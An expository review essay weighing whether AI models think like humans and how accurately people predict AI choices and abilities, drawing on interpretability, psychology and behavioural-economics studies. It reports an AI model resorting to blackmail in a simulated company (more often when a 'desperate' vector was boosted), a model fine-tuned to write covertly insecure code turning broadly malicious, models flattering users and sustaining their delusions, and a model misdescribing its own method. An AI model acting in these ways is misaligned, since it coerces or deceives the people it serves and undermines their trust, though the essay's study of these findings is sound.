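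Pope cites two findings about neural networks. Researchers have joined parts of separately trained networks and found that they work together. Others trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million adjustable numbers by varying only 40 combinations of them. Both findings concern similarities among networks, so they suggest that AI models will resemble one another, not that they will resemble people. The second is also weaker than it sounds, because the researchers found the 40 combinations by first training the network in the ordinary way. The point about human writing is better because it gives a reason to expect AI models to resemble humans in particular.

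Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* that a system can predict people without being like them. They imagine an actress who learns to predict each of the drunks in a bar. She doesn't get drunk by doing this, and if she did, her predictions would get worse. People can predict anger by becoming a little angry themselves because they already have the machinery. A network starts without that machinery and has to predict many different people, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to find some other method. In *If AIs are trained on human data ...* they grant that human writing makes human concepts more prominent in a model, but they don't think this helps much, because a system can have a concept of kindness without being kind.

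The actress shows that predicting a state doesn't require being in it. But drunkenness is a convenient example because it makes people worse at predicting, and a persistent wish to finish a job may not. The actress also has her own personality to return to after the show, and it isn't clear that a language model has one.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run a company that aims to automate work, complain that the book relies on vague theory, parables and analogies. That is a fair criticism of the actress analogy, although a lack of evidence for alien motives isn't evidence for human ones. Researchers can now look inside the models for evidence.

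### Emotions in a language model

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over its stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They call the result an emotion vector, a pattern of activity that goes with stories about, say, desperate people.

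The vectors responded to meaning, not just to emotional words. Changing only the number of milligrams in a user's message about taking Tylenol for back pain changed the vectors' activity.

These vectors also affected the model's choices. The researchers offered it pairs of activities from a list of 64 and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. The gap between two ratings predicts how often the model will choose one activity over the other. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. The researchers then strengthened a vector while the model processed some of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised their ratings by an average of 212 points, which would increase an activity's chance of being chosen from 50 percent to about 77 percent. The "hostile" vector lowered them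 by an average of 303 points, which would reduce that chance from 50 percent to about 15 percent.

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) describes a more alarming result from the same research. In a simulated company, the model used blackmail in 22 percent of trials. Increasing the "desperate" vector and decreasing the "calm" one raised the rate to 72 percent, and the opposite change reduced it to zero.

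*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) reports that the model's emotion vectors differ mainly in how pleasant the emotion is and how worked up a person feeling it would be. People in very different cultures can usually tell these same two things from a face. The vectors for the speaker's own emotions also overlap with those from stories about other people. So in this model, knowledge of other people's emotions does affect the model's own behavior, at least while it is playing a character.

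Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and stress that they don't imply any feeling. They also found a difference from humans. The vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whether it belongs to the user, a character in a story or the assistant. The researchers found no lasting activity that amounts to the assistant's mood, though the network can use earlier parts of the conversation to compute what the mood should be.

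Goldenberg and Gross think even the term "functional emotions" goes too far. They point out that in humans, the same emotion produces different brain activity in different people and on different occasions, so they take a consistent vector for fear to be a concept of fear rather than fear itself. This objection is fairly weak, because averaging over 1,200 stories would produce a single vector however much the individual cases varied.

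Goldenberg and Gross's other objection is better. Besides changing what a person says, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts for a while, and they see no sign of this in Claude. They infer its absence partly from the network's structure, which is fixed at each step. But a fixed network can still give more weight to some parts of a text than to others, depending on its activity at the time, and a person's brain isn't rewired during a fright either. A more convincing test would be to strengthen the "afraid" vector and measure which parts of the text the network then uses.

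### The assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) suggests why a language model might have such human-like patterns. In pretraining, the network learns to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. So a user is talking to something like a character in a story the network is writing. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend reasoning about the assistant's psychology in human terms, which is nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's advice.

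An experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues in 2025 fits this account well. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave malicious answers about a fifth of the time to questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. This didn't happen when the users in the training examples had asked for the flaws for a computer security class. The result makes sense if training changes the character, since a person who secretly sabotages code probably has other faults, but it is strange if training only teaches a skill.

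It is less clear whether anything lies behind the character. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the persona model with the "Shoggoth" view, named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. On this view, the network has aims of its own and uses the assistant as a mask. The emotion experiments can't rule this out, because they started from characters' emotions. The persona account may also become less accurate as developers rely more on rewards for correct answers, which don't come from any character in human writing.

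### Comparisons with brains and behaviour

Networks that learn from different material could develop similar representations because they are all learning about the same world. Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that this happens as models become more capable, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. They compared which items each network represents as similar, much as Haxby did with the brains of people watching a film. Pierucci and colleagues describe a later study that corrected for larger models' tendency to score higher on such comparisons. After the correction, the evidence for overall similarity was much weaker, but the networks' representations still tended to match on which items were closest to a given item.

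Such agreement would be more relevant here if it extended to brains. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported in 2021 that the activity of language models could predict people's brain responses to sentences, and that models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain responses better. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues showed that some of this success came from how the predictions were tested. Brain activity changes little from one moment to the next, so a program trained on some moments and tested on the moments in between can do well without any knowledge of language. Language models may still resemble brains to some degree, but the high scores exaggerate the resemblance.

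In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a model of human behaviour. They built it by further training Llama, Meta's language model, on more than ten million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than the specialised models that psychologists had designed. The further training also made the model's internal activity better at predicting brain scans.

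Critics replied that good predictions don't make Centaur a model of the human mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall as many as 256 digits in a memory test, while people usually recall about seven. When Wei Liu and Nai Ding changed the instructions so that the same option was always correct, Centaur often still chose what people had chosen under the original instructions. It had apparently learned patterns in people's answers without fully using the question. Centaur is good evidence that human choices are regular enough for a language model to learn, but weaker evidence that the model makes choices as people do.

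### Sums, line breaks and uneven abilities

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The network used two routes at once. One estimated the size of the answer, and the other calculated its last digit, which is 5 because 6 plus 9 is 15. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, only 95 fits. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

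A language model that finds the answer to a sum in one way and describes another is often used as an example of how alien such models are, but people do something similar. They have a sense of approximate quantity as well as memorised sums, and they often explain their own behaviour wrongly. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers comparing four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none of them mentioned position as a reason. The model's wrong explanation has a different source, though. The model learned to do sums by predicting answers and to explain sums by predicting explanations, and nothing in that training had to connect the two.

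Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes a stranger mechanism. To predict where a line of text will break, Claude represents quantities as positions along spiral curves in a six-dimensional space, and rotates the curves to do calculations with them. People experience nothing like this when they reach the end of a line, but they don't experience their neurons either. In 2022 Richard Gardner and colleagues found that the activity of certain position-tracking cells in rats forms the shape of a doughnut's surface. To find out whether a mechanism is alien, we would have to compare it with what brains do, not with what thinking feels like, and for most mental abilities nobody knows enough about the brain to do so.

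A model's abilities may be a clearer sign of difference. In 2023 GPT-4 outscored most human candidates on a range of difficult exams but couldn't reliably count the words in a sentence, which anyone who passed those exams could do. This was partly because models receive text as tokens, which don't correspond neatly to words or letters. Later models have largely overcome this weakness, but it shows that how hard a task is for a person can be a poor guide to how hard it is for a model.

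### What "alien" can mean

Pierucci and colleagues point out that writers use "alien" for several different properties, and it helps to keep them apart.

| What differs | Can humans describe it? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Yes | Passing hard exams but miscounting words |
| Goals | Yes | Encouraging a user's delusions |
| Ideas | Yes, after seeing them | AlphaGo's surprising move |
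| Concepts | No, or only poorly | An open question |

Yudkowsky and Soares care most about goals, and they give the example in the table. They say that some models seem to put effort into keeping psychotic people psychotic, which no developer intended. Such a goal would be disturbing, but the explanation may be flattery, which is familiar to humans. If users give higher ratings to replies that agree with them, training will produce a model that flatters them.

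People can learn unfamiliar ideas from an artificial mind. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned entirely by playing against itself, and selected ones that human games didn't seem to contain. After studying examples, all four top grandmasters in the study got better at solving positions of that kind.

Pierucci and colleagues focus mainly on concepts that can't be taught this way, which they call xeno-representations. Part of their argument is mathematical. If we treat a network's possible internal states as an infinite set, there are uncountably many ways to divide them into two groups, but only countably many finite descriptions, so most of the divisions have no description in any human language. A real network has a finite number of states, N, but there are still 2ᴺ ways to divide them, far too many for anyone to describe.

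The calculation is correct, but it applies equally to the states of a human brain or a bucket of water. It has the same weakness as the diagram of the sphere. A huge number of possible distinctions doesn't show that training produces any that humans can't understand, and Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show that it does. They propose looking for stable internal patterns that affect behaviour but that no human description fits well.

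They also reasonably point out that researchers usually begin with a human concept and look for it in the network, so finding human concepts isn't surprising. Sofroniew and colleagues began with 171 English words for emotions. Their method was not designed to find any state that might influence Claude's choices but match no human emotion. The emotion vectors show that the model has something in common with people, but they don't show how much else it contains.

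### From the village idiot to Einstein

Yudkowsky drew another prediction from human unity. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, he argues that the brains of Einstein and a village idiot must have almost the same design. If so, the two are close together on any scale that also includes mice and superhuman machines, and a steadily improving AI should pass from one to the other quickly. One of the first commenters stated this conclusion explicitly, writing that AI between these two levels would probably not last long.

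The prediction requires both that human brains are similar and that similar designs perform similarly. The second condition fails in chess. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1,500 would score about one point in 1,800 games against one rated 2,800, even though both have human brains. Most of the difference comes from years of practice, and perhaps from brain settings that suit the game. A computer program still has to improve by 1,300 points to get from the weaker player's level to the stronger player's, however little their brains differ.

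Chess programs took a long time to progress from roughly the level of a club player to that of the world champion. In 1967, a program called Mac Hack played in human tournaments at a rating of about 1,500. In 1997, Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who was rated about 2,800. That is an average gain of a little over 40 points a year for 30 years.

AI improved much faster at mathematics. In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a test of competition problems on which a computer science student who didn't much like mathematics scored about 40 percent. Google's model Minerva scored 50 percent in 2022. Google DeepMind's systems narrowly missed a gold medal at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and both Google DeepMind and OpenAI achieved gold-medal scores in 2025.

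So AI went from roughly the level of that reluctant student to an Olympiad gold medal in about three years, a tenth of the time the crossing took in chess. The two distances aren't quite comparable, because Olympiad contestants are gifted school students and Kasparov was the best player in the world. Yudkowsky could fairly say that his prediction was about general intelligence, and that language models test it better than chess programs do. But he didn't specify what he meant by "quickly", and people's brains are as alike when they play chess as when they do mathematics. The differences between the two cases include better learning methods, a vast written record of human mathematics, answers that a computer can check, and far more money. These could make AI improve quickly at mathematics even if human brains differed greatly.

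The prediction also assumes that machines move along a single scale of intelligence. Pierucci and colleagues cite Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who argues that machine and human intelligence can't be compared on a single scale. In 2023 GPT-4 was above most exam candidates in one respect and below a schoolchild in another, so it had no single position between the village idiot and Einstein.

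## How accurately do people predict what AI systems will do?

Anyone who judged GPT-4 by its exam results in 2023 would have wrongly expected that it could count the words in a sentence. Several research teams have since measured such mistakes, some by asking people to predict what an AI system would choose and others by asking them which tasks it could do.

### Guessing a chatbot's choices

In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026), 300 Americans made nine decisions involving small amounts of real money. The decisions were about taking risks, waiting for a larger payment, sharing with a stranger, and playing games whose outcome depends on other players. The participants then predicted what OpenAI's chatbot GPT-4o chose, on average, when instructed to decide for a busy human user. They could read those instructions, and they earned ten cents for each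 prediction within 10 percent of the right answer.

The researchers scored the average prediction for each task by the formula

score = 1 − |prediction − AI's choice| / (|prediction − AI's choice| + |prediction − human choice|)

A score of 0 means the prediction matched the participants' own average choice, and 1 means it matched the AI's choice. In one task, participants could give a stranger some of their 100 tokens. They gave 27 on average and predicted that the chatbot would give 32, but it gave 49. The prediction was 17.3 tokens from the AI's choice and 4.4 from their own, so the score was 1 − 17.3/21.7, or 0.20. No other task had a higher score.

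| Task | People chose | People predicted | GPT-4o chose | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give away some of 100 tokens | 27 | 32 | 49 | 0.20 |
| The same, but the stranger gets double | 29 | 33 | 64 | 0.11 |
| Bet some of 100 tokens on a 35 percent chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 | 0.15 |
| Cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma (percent) | 57 | 51 | 10 | 0.13 |
| Guess two-thirds of the average guess, from 0 to 100 | 51 | 49 | 24 | 0.08 |

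The sharing tasks are the best evidence that people were using humans as their model. In the last two tasks in the table, the average prediction was close to the middle of the scale, where people might also guess if they had no idea. But in the first sharing task, a middle guess of 50 would have been almost exactly right, so guessing the middle doesn't explain people's error there. The score also ignores direction. People expected the chatbot to bet slightly more than they did, and it bet far less, so their score of 0.15 doesn't mean they partly understood it.

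Participants also relied on their own choices when predicting the chatbot's, as people do when they overestimate how many others agree with them. For every ten extra tokens a participant gave away in the first task, their prediction for the chatbot was about 3.5 tokens higher. Generous participants also predicted more generosity in a sharing task they hadn't done themselves, so they weren't just repeating their earlier answers.

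In September 2025, He and colleagues asked 300 other people to predict people's choices instead of a chatbot's. These participants relied on their own choices about as much as the earlier participants had, but their predictions were much more accurate. In the first sharing task, for example, they predicted 24 tokens and the actual average was 20. So people don't seem to project more onto a chatbot than onto a stranger. Projecting leads to larger errors with the chatbot because the chatbot is less like them.

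He and colleagues also show mathematically that people who project in this way can be worse off when an AI system improves. Suppose someone's own rough guess is typically wrong by 6 units, and they think the AI's errors are half as large as they really are. If the AI is typically wrong by 14, the person expects an error of 7 and decides themselves. If developers then reduce the AI's error to 10, the person expects 5, lets the AI decide, and ends up with an error of 10 instead of 6. The experiment didn't test whether people actually do this.

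### When abilities don't go together

A person who can do a hard task can usually do easier ones of the same kind. Predictions about what an AI system can do go wrong when they assume the same is true of the system.

Suppose half the people taking a maths test are strong and half are weak. The strong ones solve 95 percent of the easy problems and 60 percent of the hard ones, and the weak ones solve 60 and 10 percent. A random test-taker then has a 35 percent chance of solving a hard problem. If that person fails an easy problem, the chance that they are strong drops from 50 to 11 percent, and their chance of solving a hard problem drops to about 16 percent.

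Now take an AI system that solves 80 percent of both kinds of problem, and whose failures have nothing to do with what people find hard. It will fail one easy problem in five, and after each of these failures it will still have an 80 percent chance of solving a hard one. An observer who treats it like a person will say 16 percent. (If the observer doesn't know the system's overall success rate, a failure is still a bad sign. But failing an easy problem is no worse a sign than failing a hard one.)

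In August 2023, Dreyfuss and Raux tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 multiple-choice problems from international school tests (*Human Learning about AI*, 2024). It solved 82 percent of them, and how hard people found a problem made almost no difference to whether it succeeded. Yet the 911 people who predicted its performance expected it to solve about 90 percent of the easiest problems and 65 percent of the hardest. Participants who then saw it solve a very hard problem raised their estimates for another hard problem by roughly 13 percentage points more than those who saw it solve an easy one.

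People also react strongly to mistakes no human would make. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents useless answers from a parenting-advice chatbot. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat is useless but understandable, while one about baby food is strange. Of the parents who saw the more understandable failures, 49 percent chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 39 percent of those who saw stranger ones. Both kinds came from the same chatbot, and most of its answers were very useful.

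Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and literature. When the questions were paired at random, people mostly didn't change their estimates. The researchers then trained a small language model to predict when people would revise their estimates, and used it to compare human expectations with the answers of eight models, from Alpaca, a small early model, to GPT-4.

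Vafa and colleagues give an example of how a more capable model can do worse in use. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. The second model is more capable, but a user who sees it do multivariable calculus will probably trust it with all three subjects. If the user gives it equal numbers of problems in each, it will be right two-thirds of the time, while the first model will always be right because the user gives it only arithmetic.

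The evidence that this happens with real models is weaker than the example. GPT-4 matched expectations best when users were assumed to give a model every question they thought it would probably get right, scoring 0.57 against Alpaca's 0.47. When mistakes were assumed to be so serious that users would insist on 99 percent confidence, GPT-4 came last, but only by 0.379 to Alpaca's 0.392. The second score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the answers a model gets wrong, and a model that is usually right makes people more confident in general, including about its few mistakes. The researchers calculated what users would do rather than observing people use a model. Their results show that a better model can inspire misplaced confidence, but not that people were worse off with GPT-4.

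These odd patterns of ability may arise partly because models generalise by wording. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that the similarity of two texts' tokens predicts a model's responses better than the similarity of their meanings. Older models, for example, often treated "good" and "bad" as nearly the same because the two words appear in similar sentences. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns researchers about "potemkin understanding", in which a model can define a concept such as metaphor but can't reliably recognise examples that would be easy for a person who gave the same definition.

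### Do newer models behave more predictably?

Developers have since replaced all the models in these experiments, so the exact errors may no longer apply. The experiment by He and colleagues partly tests the earlier findings on a newer model, though it concerned choices rather than abilities. They also compared the predictions with three other models from Google and OpenAI. In the first sharing task, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave nothing, GPT-4o-mini gave 31 tokens and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 89, so the prediction of 32 was only one token off for GPT-4o-mini.

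In 31 of the 36 comparisons (nine tasks for each of four models), the prediction was closer to people's choices than to the model's. But some of the error was unavoidable, because participants didn't know which model they were predicting and no single answer could have been right for all four. He and colleagues point out that participants' reliance on their own choices should be less sensitive to changes in the models. If a generous person and a selfish one make different predictions about the same chatbot, at least one of them is wrong, whatever the chatbot does.

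*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews fifteen studies from 2022 to 2026 in which models and people played strategic games. It reports that models are consistently fairer than people, more cooperative, or closer to the choices that game theory recommends. But opposite results can fit that description. In a prisoner's dilemma, a model that cooperates more than people counts as more cooperative, and one that cooperates less, as GPT-4o did, counts as closer to game theory. The review still adds evidence that people can't safely assume a model will play as they would.

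There is some evidence that more capable models are easier to predict. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a statistical procedure could use a model's behaviour in some situations to predict its behaviour in others. The procedure worked better for more capable models, which acted more consistently when the subject or wording changed. However, a person who starts from the wrong expectations might still predict a perfectly consistent model badly.

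### Expecting a calculator, or seeing people as chatbots

Some people expect AI systems to be more rational than humans. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) used a game like one in which players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. If everyone reasons perfectly and expects the others to as well, they all choose zero. Participants, especially those who were good at strategic reasoning, chose zero more often against language models than against people. Of the 11 who chose zero against the models, six said a model could work out the answer and four said they expected it to cooperate. This is consistent with He and colleagues' results, because a minority can hold this view while the average prediction stays close to human behaviour.

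Fluent language makes it hard to think of a chatbot as a machine. Users of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, believed that it understood them. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) call this impression "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds, and warn that people may have it even when they know they are talking to a program. They add that this doesn't make every psychological description of an AI system wrong.

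People make the opposite mistake when they deny a system any mind-like property because it is a machine, much as de Waal thought scientists did with animals. Lin (2026) discusses the slogan that language models are "just autocomplete" in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. The slogan fits pretraining, but it leaves out post-training and the tools developers connect to a model, which can let it search a database and use the results. Someone who takes the slogan as a full description will expect too little of the system.

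People who refuse to use words like "desperate" about a machine may miss useful ways to predict its behavior. For example, they would find it harder to anticipate how Claude's emotion vectors affected its use of blackmail, even if the model feels nothing. Lin recommends asking which tasks a system can reliably do, and treating whether it has beliefs or desires as a separate question.

*LLMorphism* (Capraro, 2026) takes its title from a mistake about people, the biased belief that human thought works like a large language model. Capraro suggests that this belief could spread in two ways. People may reason that if a chatbot talks like a person, a person probably thinks like a chatbot. They may also come to use words such as "prompt" and "training data" to talk about the mind, as earlier generations did with the vocabulary of machines and computers. A doctor who held this belief might focus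 too much on what patients say and too little on how they look.

Capraro acknowledges that there is no direct evidence yet of how common LLMorphism is or whether it does harm. Comparing people with language models isn't a mistake in itself, since people also predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned. *The New Associationism* (2026) defends using AI as a possible model of human learning, on the grounds that nobody has a well-developed theory of how human learning works. The paper accepts that the two differ profoundly, but considers what would follow if the model proved useful. This approach is reasonable as long as researchers test the comparison. The comparison fails for short-term memory, for example, because Centaur recalls digits better than people do.

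### What improves predictions?

Ordinary experience with AI doesn't seem to help people much in predicting what it will do. In He and colleagues' experiment, people who used AI at least two days a week predicted GPT-4o's choices no better than people who used it less. They also relied on their own choices about as much, though the data don't rule out a moderate improvement. This is probably because everyday use provides little relevant feedback. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for recipes doesn't find out how it would share 100 tokens. Experience may even encourage people to see chatbots as human. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a survey in which most of a representative American sample attributed some conscious experience to ChatGPT, and frequent users attributed more. But the survey can't show whether using ChatGPT caused the belief.

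Dreyfuss and Raux gave their 117 participants much better feedback. Participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a maths problem to a person or an AI system, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of both. The best policy was therefore to give easy problems to people and hard ones to the AI.

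About half the participants saw an AI that had a name and appeared to type its answers. The others saw a "black box". At the end, 34 percent of the first group gave both kinds of problem to the AI, compared with 15 percent of the second, while 55 percent of the first group and 73 percent of the second chose the best policy. Making the system seem less human apparently helped, but the groups were small and the difference in how many chose the best policy was only just statistically significant. Everyone received feedback, so the experiment can't show how much it helped. Sixty rounds of it weren't enough for many people to learn the best policy. Participants had little incentive to get it right, though, since giving the AI ten easy problems meant only about one fewer correct answer.

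Telling people where a system tends to fail can also help. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports that such descriptions improved the joint performance of people and AI in tasks involving reviews and birds, but not in one involving satellite images. The study did not measure how accurately people predicted the AI's behavior, and it predates most of the systems people now use. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) rightly call the subject understudied in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*.

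Asking an AI system about itself is unreliable. According to The Decoder's *The curse of knowledge means smarter AI models aren't better at understanding*, even GPT-5 couldn't reliably predict which tasks it would fail. Models also underestimated how hard tasks are for people, and their estimates agreed more with one another than with the human data. Asking may work better for predicting a system's choices. He and colleagues found that 11 percent of their participants copied text during the experiment, some perhaps to ask a chatbot. These participants' errors in predicting GPT-4o's choices were about 15 percent smaller.

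A safer method is to look at how often the system has succeeded before. Kandul (2023) points out that people can predict a system from its past accuracy without being able to explain how it works. But the record has to cover the same kind of task. In Vafa and colleagues' example, a perfect record in multivariable calculus would have misled the user, who also needed to test the model on single-variable calculus.
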